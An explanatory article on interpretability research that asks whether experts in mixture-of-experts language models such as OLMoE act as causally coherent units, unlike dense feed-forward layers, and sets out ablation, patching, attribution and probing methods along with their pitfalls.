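# Are the experts in mixture-of-experts models causally coherent units, unlike dense feed-forward layers?

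## How dense feed-forward layers and mixture-of-experts layers compute

Each layer of experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). The older design, the dense feed-forward network (FFN) layer, uses all of its parts for every token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts, "unlike dense FFNs, behave as causally coherent units". A causally coherent unit is a component whose inputs, outputs and effects under intervention all fit one describable function, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. If the claim is right, large models are easier to inspect than they look. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open MoE model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about a million neurons inside its experts but only 1,024 experts, few enough for a person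 to read a description of each. The claim also concerns the models that people most want to inspect, since Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, describe MoE as the dominant architecture at the frontier.

### The residual stream and the dense layer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one vector of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. In OLMo-1B, a dense model from the same institute as OLMoE, the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. Each layer makes two updates. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

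$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes each part of a layer as reading from the stream and writing to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score for each possible next token. Because each component adds its output to the stream, an analyst can split the final vector into these contributions and estimate how much each one raised a particular token's score. The estimates are approximate because the normalisation is not linear.

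Most recent models build the feed-forward layer in a form known as SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use it, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). For a token vector $x$ the layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

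The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A neuron is one entry $h_j$ of the intermediate vector $h$. To get its value, the layer takes the dot product of $x$ with row $j$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and passes the result through the Swish function, $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The layer then multiplies this by the dot product of $x$ with row $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, which we can write $w_j$, is the direction in which the neuron pushes the residual stream, and $h_j$ sets how far and with which sign. The whole layer is therefore a sum over its neurons:

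$$F(x) = \sum_j h_j\, w_j$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) treats each term of this sum as a separate update. A model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons each makes 30,000 such updates for every token, but only a few are large.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer sits in the same place and writes to the same residual stream, but it replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ smaller ones. Each expert $E_i$ usually has the SwiGLU form above, with three matrices of its own. The router is a linear map, so it consists of one more matrix, $P$, which turns the token vector into one score per expert, $s = Px$. The layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and for that token the others do no computation at all. A function such as softmax converts scores into positive routing weights $g_i$, and the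 layer adds up the weighted outputs of the selected experts:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Routing differs between models. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, apply the softmax to all 64 experts in a layer before selecting eight, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than one. Other models rescale the weights after selection so that they add up to one. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, mention other variations, such as adding noise to the router's input.

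Some models also have shared experts, which bypass the router and run for every token. A shared expert is meant to absorb common knowledge, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer whose router chose 4 of 32 experts with one whose router chose 3 of 31 and which also had a shared expert. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse, and OLMoE has no shared experts. They attribute the result to the smaller number of possible expert combinations per layer, which falls from 35,960 to 4,495 when one expert is fixed.

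Routers also need training pressure to use all of their experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without it, the first layer's router at first sent every token to a single expert, and most of the other experts stayed idle. Developers therefore commonly add a load-balancing penalty, $N \sum_i f_i P_i$, which is large when the experts that receive the largest fractions of tokens ($f_i$) also receive the most routing probability ($P_i$).

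### A dense layer is also a sum of blocks

The MoE formula adds up the outputs of separate parts, which may look like the property that makes experts special. A dense layer has it too. Divide the neurons of a dense layer into any set of non-overlapping blocks $B_1, \dots, B_M$, and the sum over neurons becomes a sum over blocks:

$$F(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{M} F_b(x), \qquad F_b(x) = \sum_{j \in B_b} h_j\, w_j$$

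The identity is exact because Swish and the entry-by-entry product act on each neuron separately, and the final step only adds the neurons' contributions. Each $F_b$ is a small SwiGLU network with its own rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and its own columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, so it has the same form as an expert.

Suppose a layer has four neurons that, for some token, write the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 3). The layer's output is their sum, (1, 4). If the first two neurons form one block and the last two form another, the blocks write (2, 1) and (−1, 3), which also add up to (1, 4). If the first neuron is instead grouped with the third and the second with the fourth, the blocks write (1, 0) and (0, 4), with the same total. The second grouping looks tidier because each block changes only one coordinate, but the layer's computation is the same under both. *MoEfication*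 (2021), an early method for splitting trained dense layers into experts, relies on this when it reorders the neurons before splitting them, since reordering leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose a router kept only the first block of the first grouping and gave it a weight of 0.6. The output would be (1.2, 0.6). An MoE layer adds this selection and weighting to a sum of blocks. In *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023) compare dense and MoE layers algebraically for an older type of layer with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. They write the dense layer as a sum over neurons, and the MoE layer as the same sum with most groups of neurons left out and each remaining neuron's term multiplied by its group's routing weight. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) likewise moves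 the routing weight inside the sum, where it rescales the contribution of each neuron in the expert.

Engineers have used this correspondence to convert layers in both directions. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, split trained dense SwiGLU layers into shared and routed experts. Before any fine-tuning, the error for each token equals the summed output of the experts that are switched off, so it is zero when every expert is on. Kim and colleagues do the reverse, concatenating selected experts of a trained MoE model into one dense layer. When they copy experts without averaging them, every neuron keeps exactly the activation it had inside its expert. The dense layer cannot reproduce routing weights that change from token to token, so they substitute fixed ones.

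For a single token, an MoE layer without shared experts is a dense layer made of the $k$ selected experts placed side by side, each scaled by its routing weight. Anything that follows from additivity alone therefore also holds for any block of neurons in a dense layer. For example, one can measure how much either an expert or a dense block adds to the score of a word. The two designs differ across many tokens, because training adjusts all of a dense layer's neurons on every token but adjusts an expert's neurons only on tokens for which that expert ran. The designers also fix the boundaries between experts before training begins, whereas the analyst chooses where to divide a dense layer into blocks. If experts turn out to have coherent functions, these differences are the likely reason.

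### The same number of neurons, from a larger stock

OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B are convenient to compare because both have 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, and both use 8,192 feed-forward neurons per layer for each token. In OLMo-1B, these are all the neurons in the layer. Each OLMoE layer has 65,536 neurons, divided into 64 experts of 1,024, and the router selects 8 experts for each token. There are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 experts from 64.

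A layer's routing sparsity is the share of its experts that run for each token, $k/N$, and a smaller share means sparser routing. OLMoE's is 8/64, or 12.5%. The table shows the same calculation for three other MoE models that Herbst and colleagues studied: Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral.

| Model | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Experts run per token | Neurons used per token | Neurons in the layer | Routing sparsity |
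|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (dense) | – | – | – | 8,192 | 8,192 | – |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 1,024 | 8 | 8,192 | 65,536 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 768 | 8 | 6,144 | 98,304 | 6.25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 4 | 11,520 | 92,160 | 12.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 14,336 | 2 | 28,672 | 114,688 | 25% |

One Mixtral expert has more neurons than an entire feed-forward layer of OLMo-1B. If an expert has one job and a dense layer has many, size alone cannot explain the difference, so the explanation has to come from how the router selects experts for each token.

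The released OLMo-1B and OLMoE also differ in ways unrelated to experts. OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for the dense model, and used a different data mix and normalisation method. Any of these could cause a difference between their neurons. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a more closely matched pair for 130 billion tokens each, with the same widths and, apart from the MoE changes, the same configuration. They used this pair to compare performance, and found that the MoE model reached the dense model's final level with about a third of the tokens.

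### Polysemanticity, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The case for experts starts from the difficulty of interpreting individual neurons. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, such as legal citations and chemical names. An analyst who sees a polysemantic neuron fire cannot tell which of these concepts is present.

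The standard explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if they may overlap. The overlap causes interference: when one concept is present, the readings for every concept whose direction overlaps with it also shift a little. These errors are tolerable if most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in ordinary text. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) point out in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Concepts may lie at right angles to each other without lining up with individual neurons, in which case the neurons are polysemantic even though the concepts' directions don't overlap.

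Researchers commonly try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on a model's activations. It maps an activation vector to a longer one, keeps only a few entries active, and reconstructs the original vector from those. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Ideally each entry of the longer vector, called a feature, stands for one concept. Herbst and colleagues object to the extra training, since an analyst needs a separate autoencoder for every layer, whereas experts are already part of the model.

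Chaudhari and colleagues used toy networks to study how routing might reduce superposition. The networks had to compress and recover 20 artificial features. A dense network with six hidden dimensions stored 10 of the features, and an MoE network with three experts of two dimensions each, one of which ran at a time, stored 8. Any feature in the dense network could interfere with any other, but features in different MoE experts could not interfere because the experts never ran on the same input. In a larger version with 100 features, superposition fell as the number of experts rose, with the total number of parameters held equal. The dense network reconstructed its input somewhat better, though the gap narrowed as experts were added. OLMoE, however, runs eight experts at once, and all eight write to one residual stream, where their outputs can overlap. The toy result is therefore a stronger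 reason to expect less superposition inside an expert than to expect clean separation between experts.

### Why an expert might have one job when a dense layer does not

Herbst and colleagues argue that no short description could cover a dense layer's total output, because it mixes a great many computations. The layer processes every token, and its neurons are polysemantic and, they write, fire on almost all tokens. Herbst and colleagues infer from k-sparse probing, a test of how few neurons suffice to detect a concept, that an expert's neurons are less polysemantic. The router also sends each expert only some of the tokens, and earlier studies suggest that these are related in meaning or grammar. If most neurons in an expert carry one concept each, and its inputs belong to one family, then its total output should amount to one task. Herbst and colleagues call this combination "modular monosemanticity".

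Part of the contrast comes from comparing a single expert with an entire dense layer. An entire MoE layer also processes every token, and its total output is as mixed as a dense layer's. An expert should instead be compared with a block of dense neurons. Herbst and colleagues extend their argument to blocks, holding that any group of dense neurons is likely to be doing thousands of things at once, but this depends on the premise that dense neurons fire nearly all the time.

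Measurements of dense layers count against that premise. In a small ReLU model with 2,053 neurons per layer, Csordás and colleagues found that on average fewer than 200 were non-zero for a given token. SwiGLU neurons are seldom exactly zero, but Pei and colleagues report that most activations in Llama-2-7B, a dense model from Meta, are close to zero. They also counted how often each neuron ranked among the 1,000 most active in its layer. Most neurons did so for roughly 7% of tokens, while a minority did so for nearly all. The typical figure is low partly because only 1,000 of about 11,000 neurons can qualify for any token. But the method doesn't explain the wide spread between neurons, which shows that many dense neurons matter mainly for particular inputs. A block of dense neurons that tend to fire together could therefore be nearly inactive on most tokens, much like an expert that the router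 has not selected. Experiments would have to determine whether such blocks pass the tests that experts pass.

The claim that each expert receives a coherent family of tokens also needs qualifying, because routing sparsity fixes how much text the average expert processes. In OLMoE, each token goes to 8 of 64 experts, so the average expert processes one token in eight, and load balancing pushes every expert towards that average. The fraction is one in sixteen in Qwen3-30B-A3B and one in four in Mixtral. Closing LaTeX brackets does not make up an eighth of ordinary text, so an expert with that label must do something else on most of its tokens or produce very little output on them. Herbst and colleagues allow for the second possibility. They choose the examples behind each label according to the size of the expert's output, not whether the router selected the expert.

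*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives reasons to expect each expert to do several unrelated jobs. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so some must share an expert. By the logic of superposition, topics that rarely occur together are the easiest to combine, because they seldom interfere. An expert might then handle anatomy and tax law more easily than anatomy and surgery. Load balancing could also give experts unrelated jobs when training batches are small. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router can keep all the experts in use only by spreading tokens from the same subject across many of them. On this account, an expert resembles a polysemantic neuron on a larger scale.

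Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are coherent enough for a short label to be useful, but they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they allow that superposition between experts is possible. They ran their labelling and attribution tests only on experts, so their contrast with dense FFNs rests on the neuron probes and on the argument about which tokens each component processes.

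## What evidence would show that an expert does one job

The phrase "causally coherent unit" combines several claims, and some could be true of an expert while others are false. Suppose an analyst describes an expert as closing LaTeX brackets. If the description is right, the expert should be most active on tokens that a closing bracket could follow, and its output should raise the score of closing brackets. Removing the expert should make the model worse at closing brackets but hardly affect unrelated abilities, such as writing French. Restoring the expert's output, or forcing it to run, should restore the model's ability to close brackets. These results should be stronger than those for an expert picked at random. To support the contrast with dense layers, they should also be stronger than those for a block of dense neurons of the same size.

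| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the tokens sent to the expert belong together | The router sorts text in a describable way | Whether the expert makes any use of what the tokens share |
| Outputs: the expert pushes predictions in one describable direction | The expert's direct contribution fits the description | Whether the model's answer depends on that contribution |
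| Removal: taking the expert out harms the job | The model relies on the expert for the job | Whether the expert does other jobs as well |
| Selectivity: removal harms little else | The harm stays within the job, among the abilities tested | Harm to abilities that nobody tested |
| Restoring or forcing: the expert's output brings the job back | The output is enough, given the rest of the run | Whether other experts would do as well |
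| Comparison: random experts and dense blocks do worse | The result is specific to this expert, or to experts in general | Which feature of training or routing explains it |

### Observing and intervening

An analyst can check inputs and outputs while the model runs normally, but the other tests require changing its computation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to research on the internals of language models. A question about association is whether an expert tends to be active when the model closes a bracket. A question about intervention is how altering the expert's output changes bracket-closing on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual question is whether the model would have closed the bracket on a particular prompt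 without the expert. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

Association is not enough to show that an expert does a job, because two things can occur together without either causing the other. For example, an attention layer might detect an open bracket and write that information to the residual stream, where both the router and a later layer could read it. The router could then select the expert at every open bracket even if the later layer alone closed it.

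Joshi and colleagues classify automatically written labels as evidence of association. If a label predicts when a component will be active on new text, that doesn't confirm that the component has any causal role. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

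Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, apply Pearl's distinction between observation and intervention to experts. They intervened by setting an expert's output to zero at one token and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. They found that observational statistics, such as how often the router picks an expert, did not reliably predict the results of these interventions.

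Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim about a neural network requires a statement of what stays fixed, even though a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. For an expert, this means deciding whether the router may choose a replacement, whether the other experts keep their weights, and whether later layers may respond. Different decisions can give very different answers for the same prompt.

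### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the name for estimating each component's share of a token's score, or logit. Herbst and colleagues use it to support their causal claim: they rank experts by their attributions and do not remove any. For a component that writes the vector $v$ to the residual stream, they give the attribution to token $t$ as

$$A_{v \to t} = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v)^{\top}\, W_U[:, t]$$

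Here $W_U[:, t]$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and $\mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}$ is a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation. For a selected expert, $v$ is the weighted output $g_i E_i(x)$.

Many models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides the final vector $z$ by its root-mean-square size $\sigma(z)$ and multiplies each entry $j$ by a learned number $\gamma_j$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, make this step linear by keeping $\sigma(z)$ at its value from the original run. An expert's attribution is then

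$$A_{i \to t} = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)} \sum_j \gamma_j\, g_i\, E_i(x)_j\, W_U[j, t]$$

With $\sigma(z)$ fixed, the attributions of all components, together with that of the token's initial vector, add up exactly to the token's score.

The calculation uses a single ordinary run and changes nothing in it, so it measures what each component added to the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues show that the result matches the size of the direct effect, which is how much the score would change if someone set the component's output to zero while holding every other component's output at its original value. Actually removing the component measures the total effect, because later layers take the altered residual stream as input and change their own outputs.

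The direct and total effects can differ in either direction. An early expert may write information that later layers need but that does not directly affect the next word. Its attribution is then near zero, even though removing it does great harm. Later layers may also compensate for a missing component, so that removing one with a large attribution has little effect. When McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a dense model with 7 billion parameters, they found little correlation except in the late layers. A high attribution therefore supports the claim that an expert directly promotes a word, but does not show whether the model needs the expert to predict it. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with further tests, including ablations, which remove a component's output and measure the change.

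### Two ways to remove an expert

Suppose a router selects two experts for a token. Expert A has a routing weight of 0.6 and adds 2.0 to the score of a closing bracket. Expert B has a weight of 0.4 and adds 1.5. Together they contribute

$$0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.8$$

One way to remove A is to set its output to zero and leave everything else unchanged. B still contributes 0.6, so the total falls by 1.2, which is A's direct contribution. Another way is to mask A in the router so that it cannot be selected. If the model then rescales B's weight to 1, B contributes 1.5 and the total falls by only 0.3. A's measured importance is four times larger with the first method, entirely because the second increases B's weight.

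With A removed, a real router would usually use its next choice, expert C, instead. Suppose the new weights are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. If C adds 3.0 to the bracket's score before weighting, the total is again 1.8 and A appears to have no importance. If C instead subtracts 2.0 before weighting, the total falls to 0.8, a drop of 1.0.

Zeroing measures what A contributed while the other experts operated normally, so it tests more directly than masking whether A has a job. Masking removes A but also brings in C, so it measures how well the model performs when A is unavailable, which matters to an engineer who wants to delete experts. C is unlikely to be a copy of A. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that in two MoE models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, almost no remaining expert predicted the output of a removed one, even after each output channel was rescaled and shifted separately.

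Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, measured how much the method of removing experts matters. They switched off the same experts each time, the least active half in every layer, and varied the method. The table gives the resulting perplexity for three of their models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

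| Model | Intact | Outputs set to zero | Remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1 | Masked, with replacements and the model's own weight rule | Masked, with replacements at their original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10.89 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 | 232.77 | 352.42 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 | 45.20 | 16.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 | 10.90 | 111.84 |

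The extreme values come from mismatches with training. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routing weights, like OLMoE's, add up to less than one. Rescaling the remaining weights to one makes the experts' combined output much larger, relative to the rest of the residual stream, than it was in training. Qwen3 always rescales its weights to one, so rescaling does little harm there, but using the original probabilities makes the experts' output too small. Removing one expert from one layer is much milder than removing half the experts in every layer, but it can cause the same distortion. An experimenter who ignores the model's rule for weighting experts may mistake a change in the scale of the whole layer's output for evidence of one expert's job.

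### Restoring and forcing an expert

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves a component's output, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with the saved output substituted, and measures how the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the patch isolates the component's role in distinguishing the two landmarks. Zeroing the component would remove everything it contributes, including anything to do with English or with locations in general.

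A patch tests different things depending on its direction. Copying a component's output from a run on the intact prompt into a run on a damaged version tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the damaged output into the intact run tests whether the original output was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, adapt the method to single experts. They damage a factual prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its subject, such as the name of a road whose location the model should give. Let $c_e$ be the weighted output of expert $e$ at the last token, or zero if the router did not select the expert in that run. They add

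$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$$

to the output of the MoE layer in the damaged run. Success means that the score of the correct answer rises relative to that of a chosen wrong one. They do not let the router choose again or rescale the other weights, so the result concerns the expert as the model used it in those two runs.

Restoring an expert's output can bring back the answer even if the expert didn't compute it alone. On the intact prompt, earlier layers may have already found the answer, and a late expert may merely pass it on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, although the circuit also needs the attention head.

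Forcing makes an expert run where the router would not have selected it, or adds the expert's typical output on unrelated text. If closing brackets then appear, the expert's output can produce them. However, a forced expert receives inputs that it rarely or never received in training, so it may not behave as it normally does. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations. Reliably controlling a behaviour this way doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to produce it.

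### Why removal can miss a real cause

Ablation can miss a component that contributes to a behaviour. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks when only one rock is removed, so testing each rock this way suggests that neither caused the damage.

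The same thing can happen to experts A and B. Suppose only they contribute to the bracket's score, and the best rival word has a score of 0.5. Setting A's output to zero leaves the bracket with a score of 0.6, and setting B's to zero leaves it with 1.2, so the model still chooses the bracket in both cases. A test that counts correct answers would therefore suggest that neither expert matters, even though removing both changes the answer.

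An experimenter who recorded the scores would have seen them fall by 1.2 and 0.6. Mueller acknowledges that causes in neural networks usually add up in this way, so each has a measurable effect, and that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. But researchers have documented a related problem, in which a backup becomes active only after the original component fails. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layers with outputs from other prompts, and found that later layers made up for roughly 70% of the lost score when the damage was in the middle of the network. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers that took over, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading word's score but lowered it less once that word had lost support. If later layers compensated for expert A at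 the same rate, removing it would lower the score by 0.36 instead of 1.2.

When an expert is removed, the model may compensate in several ways at once. Other experts selected for the same token may write similar outputs, another expert may replace the masked one, and later layers may respond. Removing experts in groups can reveal such redundancy, but testing every combination is impractical, since OLMoE's 1,024 experts form 523,776 pairs alone. Mueller recommends injecting a component's activity where it is normally absent as well as removing it where it is present, because either of two redundant causes may produce the behaviour by itself.

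If removing an expert has no effect, that therefore neither rules out that the expert has a job nor supports the claim that it has one. If several experts can close a bracket equally well, describing only one of them doesn't fully explain how the model closes brackets.

### A good label, a causal effect and selectivity

A label can score well even when the component it describes has no demonstrable effect. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older dense model. For 300 labels that scored highly under the original scoring method, neurons fired on an average of 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered on average only half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. They then swapped neuron activations between prompts, for example between versions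 of "The year after Y is" with different years, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels to the model's answers.

The original scores were high because the scoring used only ten text samples per neuron, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake would show only if one of the random samples contained "2001", which is unlikely. Expert labels based on the strongest activations have the same weakness. The failed swaps are less worrying for experts, since a single neuron may be too small to represent a concept that an expert with a thousand neurons could.

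An expert can have a real causal effect on an ability without being selective for it. If an expert's output helps keep the residual stream at a normal size, removing the expert will make the model worse at LaTeX brackets, French and arithmetic. An experimenter who tested only brackets would mistake the expert for a bracket specialist. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, found that most of the groups of experts they removed had real effects but were not robustly selective. They count a group as selective if removing it harms the intended ability at least three times as much as any other.

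Suppose an expert's supposed job is handling LaTeX brackets, and removing it raises the model's prediction error by 0.30 on LaTeX brackets, 0.08 on Python and 0.05 on French. The largest side effect is 27% of the effect on LaTeX brackets, so the expert passes. If the experimenter also tests XML tags and finds an increase of 0.12, the largest side effect becomes 40% and the expert fails, although the expert itself has not changed. Selectivity always depends on which abilities are tested, and the most informative ones to add are closely related to the supposed job.

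*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives one score for changing the intended attribute and another for leaving other attributes alone, then averages them. An intervention that changed nothing would score zero on the first and one on the second, for an average of 0.5, so reporting the two scores separately is more informative.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures selectivity by dividing the shift in the intended concept by the sum of the shifts in the others. It applies this measure to sparse autoencoder features in two small dense models, using sentences that vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject. Most features were good predictors of only one of these four concepts, but changing a feature often shifted several, so a component can respond to one concept and still influence others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to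 0.84 across the reported configurations, which means the intended shift was typically smaller than the others combined.

### Choosing the comparison

A randomly chosen expert is a weak baseline. In OLMoE, such an expert runs on only about one token in eight, and removing an expert that isn't running does nothing. If removing the expert under study has a larger effect than removing random ones, that may show only that it was running. Lu and colleagues use a stricter control, comparing each expert they study with the other experts that the router selected for the same token in the same layer. Salomone and colleagues remove experts in groups and compare each group with random groups of the same size.

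For the comparison with dense blocks, an analyst could divide each layer of OLMo-1B into eight blocks of 1,024 neurons, each the size of one OLMoE expert. Each block should contain neurons that tend to fire together, because experts could too easily look coherent next to arbitrary blocks. The analyst should choose the blocks using one body of text and test them on another, so that they are not fitted to the test text.

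The method of removal could also bias the comparison between experts and dense blocks. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacing an activation with its average to setting it to zero, because zero usually has no special meaning. Mueller makes an exception for components whose default value is zero. This arguably includes experts, since an expert contributes exactly zero whenever the router doesn't select it. A dense block's output is almost never zero, so zeroing it may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the block's job. Running both methods on both kinds of unit would show whether the choice of method affects the result.

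OLMoE has 1,024 experts, but OLMo-1B would yield only 128 blocks of the same size. Even if experts and blocks were equally coherent on average, the best of 1,024 experts would probably look more coherent than the best of 128 blocks. A fair test would compare typical units or search equally large samples of each.

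## Neurons inside experts compared with neurons in dense layers

Using k-sparse probing, Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. The argument for coherent experts starts with this finding.

### How k-sparse probing works

Suppose the concept is "this token is part of a LaTeX superscript". The experimenter collects tokens that are in superscripts (positives) and tokens that are not (negatives), runs the model on all of them, and records the activation vector $h$ of one expert or one dense layer. The next step is to rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two groups:

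$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

Here $y$ is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The experimenter keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trains a logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, to recognise superscripts from those $k$ activations alone. The experimenter then tests the classifier on tokens held back from training.

The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of positives that the classifier finds):

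$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the test data contain 100 superscript tokens and the classifier labels 90 tokens as superscript, 72 of them correctly, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.72 and F1 is 0.76.

A score that is low at $k=1$ and rises as $k$ grows suggests that the component spreads the concept over many neurons. If one neuron does about as well as 64, the component has a neuron that tracks the concept closely. That neuron may also respond to other things, in which case it is not monosemantic. For example, a neuron that fired on both superscripts and Portuguese verbs could get a perfect score on the LaTeX examples used by Herbst and colleagues, which come from scientific papers and contain hardly any Portuguese.

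### The comparison across twelve models

Herbst and colleagues probed six MoE models and six dense ones for 58 concepts. Sixteen are parts of speech, 12 concern LaTeX (such as numerators and abstracts), 20 concern code (such as loops and comments), and 10 are surface properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half positive and half negative, and used 75% for training and the rest for testing. They trained probes with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on every dense layer and every expert, then reported the score of the best layer or expert for each concept. They paired models that use similar numbers of parameters per token, but only the OLMo and Qwen pairs come from the same model family.

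The MoE models scored higher in every pairing and in all four concept categories. The difference was largest at $k=1$, where the experts often came close to their best scores but the dense layers scored well below what they reached with more neurons. Herbst and colleagues plot these differences without giving numbers, but the plotted averages run from roughly 0.8 to 1.0, so the gap at $k=1$ is at most about 0.2.

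They also compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about the same total number of parameters but uses seven times as many for each token. OLMoE scored higher, which they regard as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than raw capacity. But OLMoE also has about three times as many neurons, 1,048,576 compared with 352,256 in OLMo-7B (32 layers of 11,008). It could therefore more easily give a concept its own neuron even if routing had no effect.

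Among the MoE models, scores rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs 25% of its experts for each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. In their April 2026 preprint, Herbst and colleagues called polysemanticity "a direct function of the routing sparsity". They changed this to "a systematic relationship" in the final version. The softer wording fits the evidence better, since the models also differ in training data, expert size and number of experts.

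### Choosing the best of many experts

Reporting the best score favours models with more components. For each concept, the best score is chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but from 32 layers in OLMo-7B. Some of the advantage may be real, because a model with more components has more chances of containing a good detector. The rest arises because a probe's score on a limited number of test tokens varies by chance, so the highest of a thousand scores will usually overstate how well that probe detects the concept.

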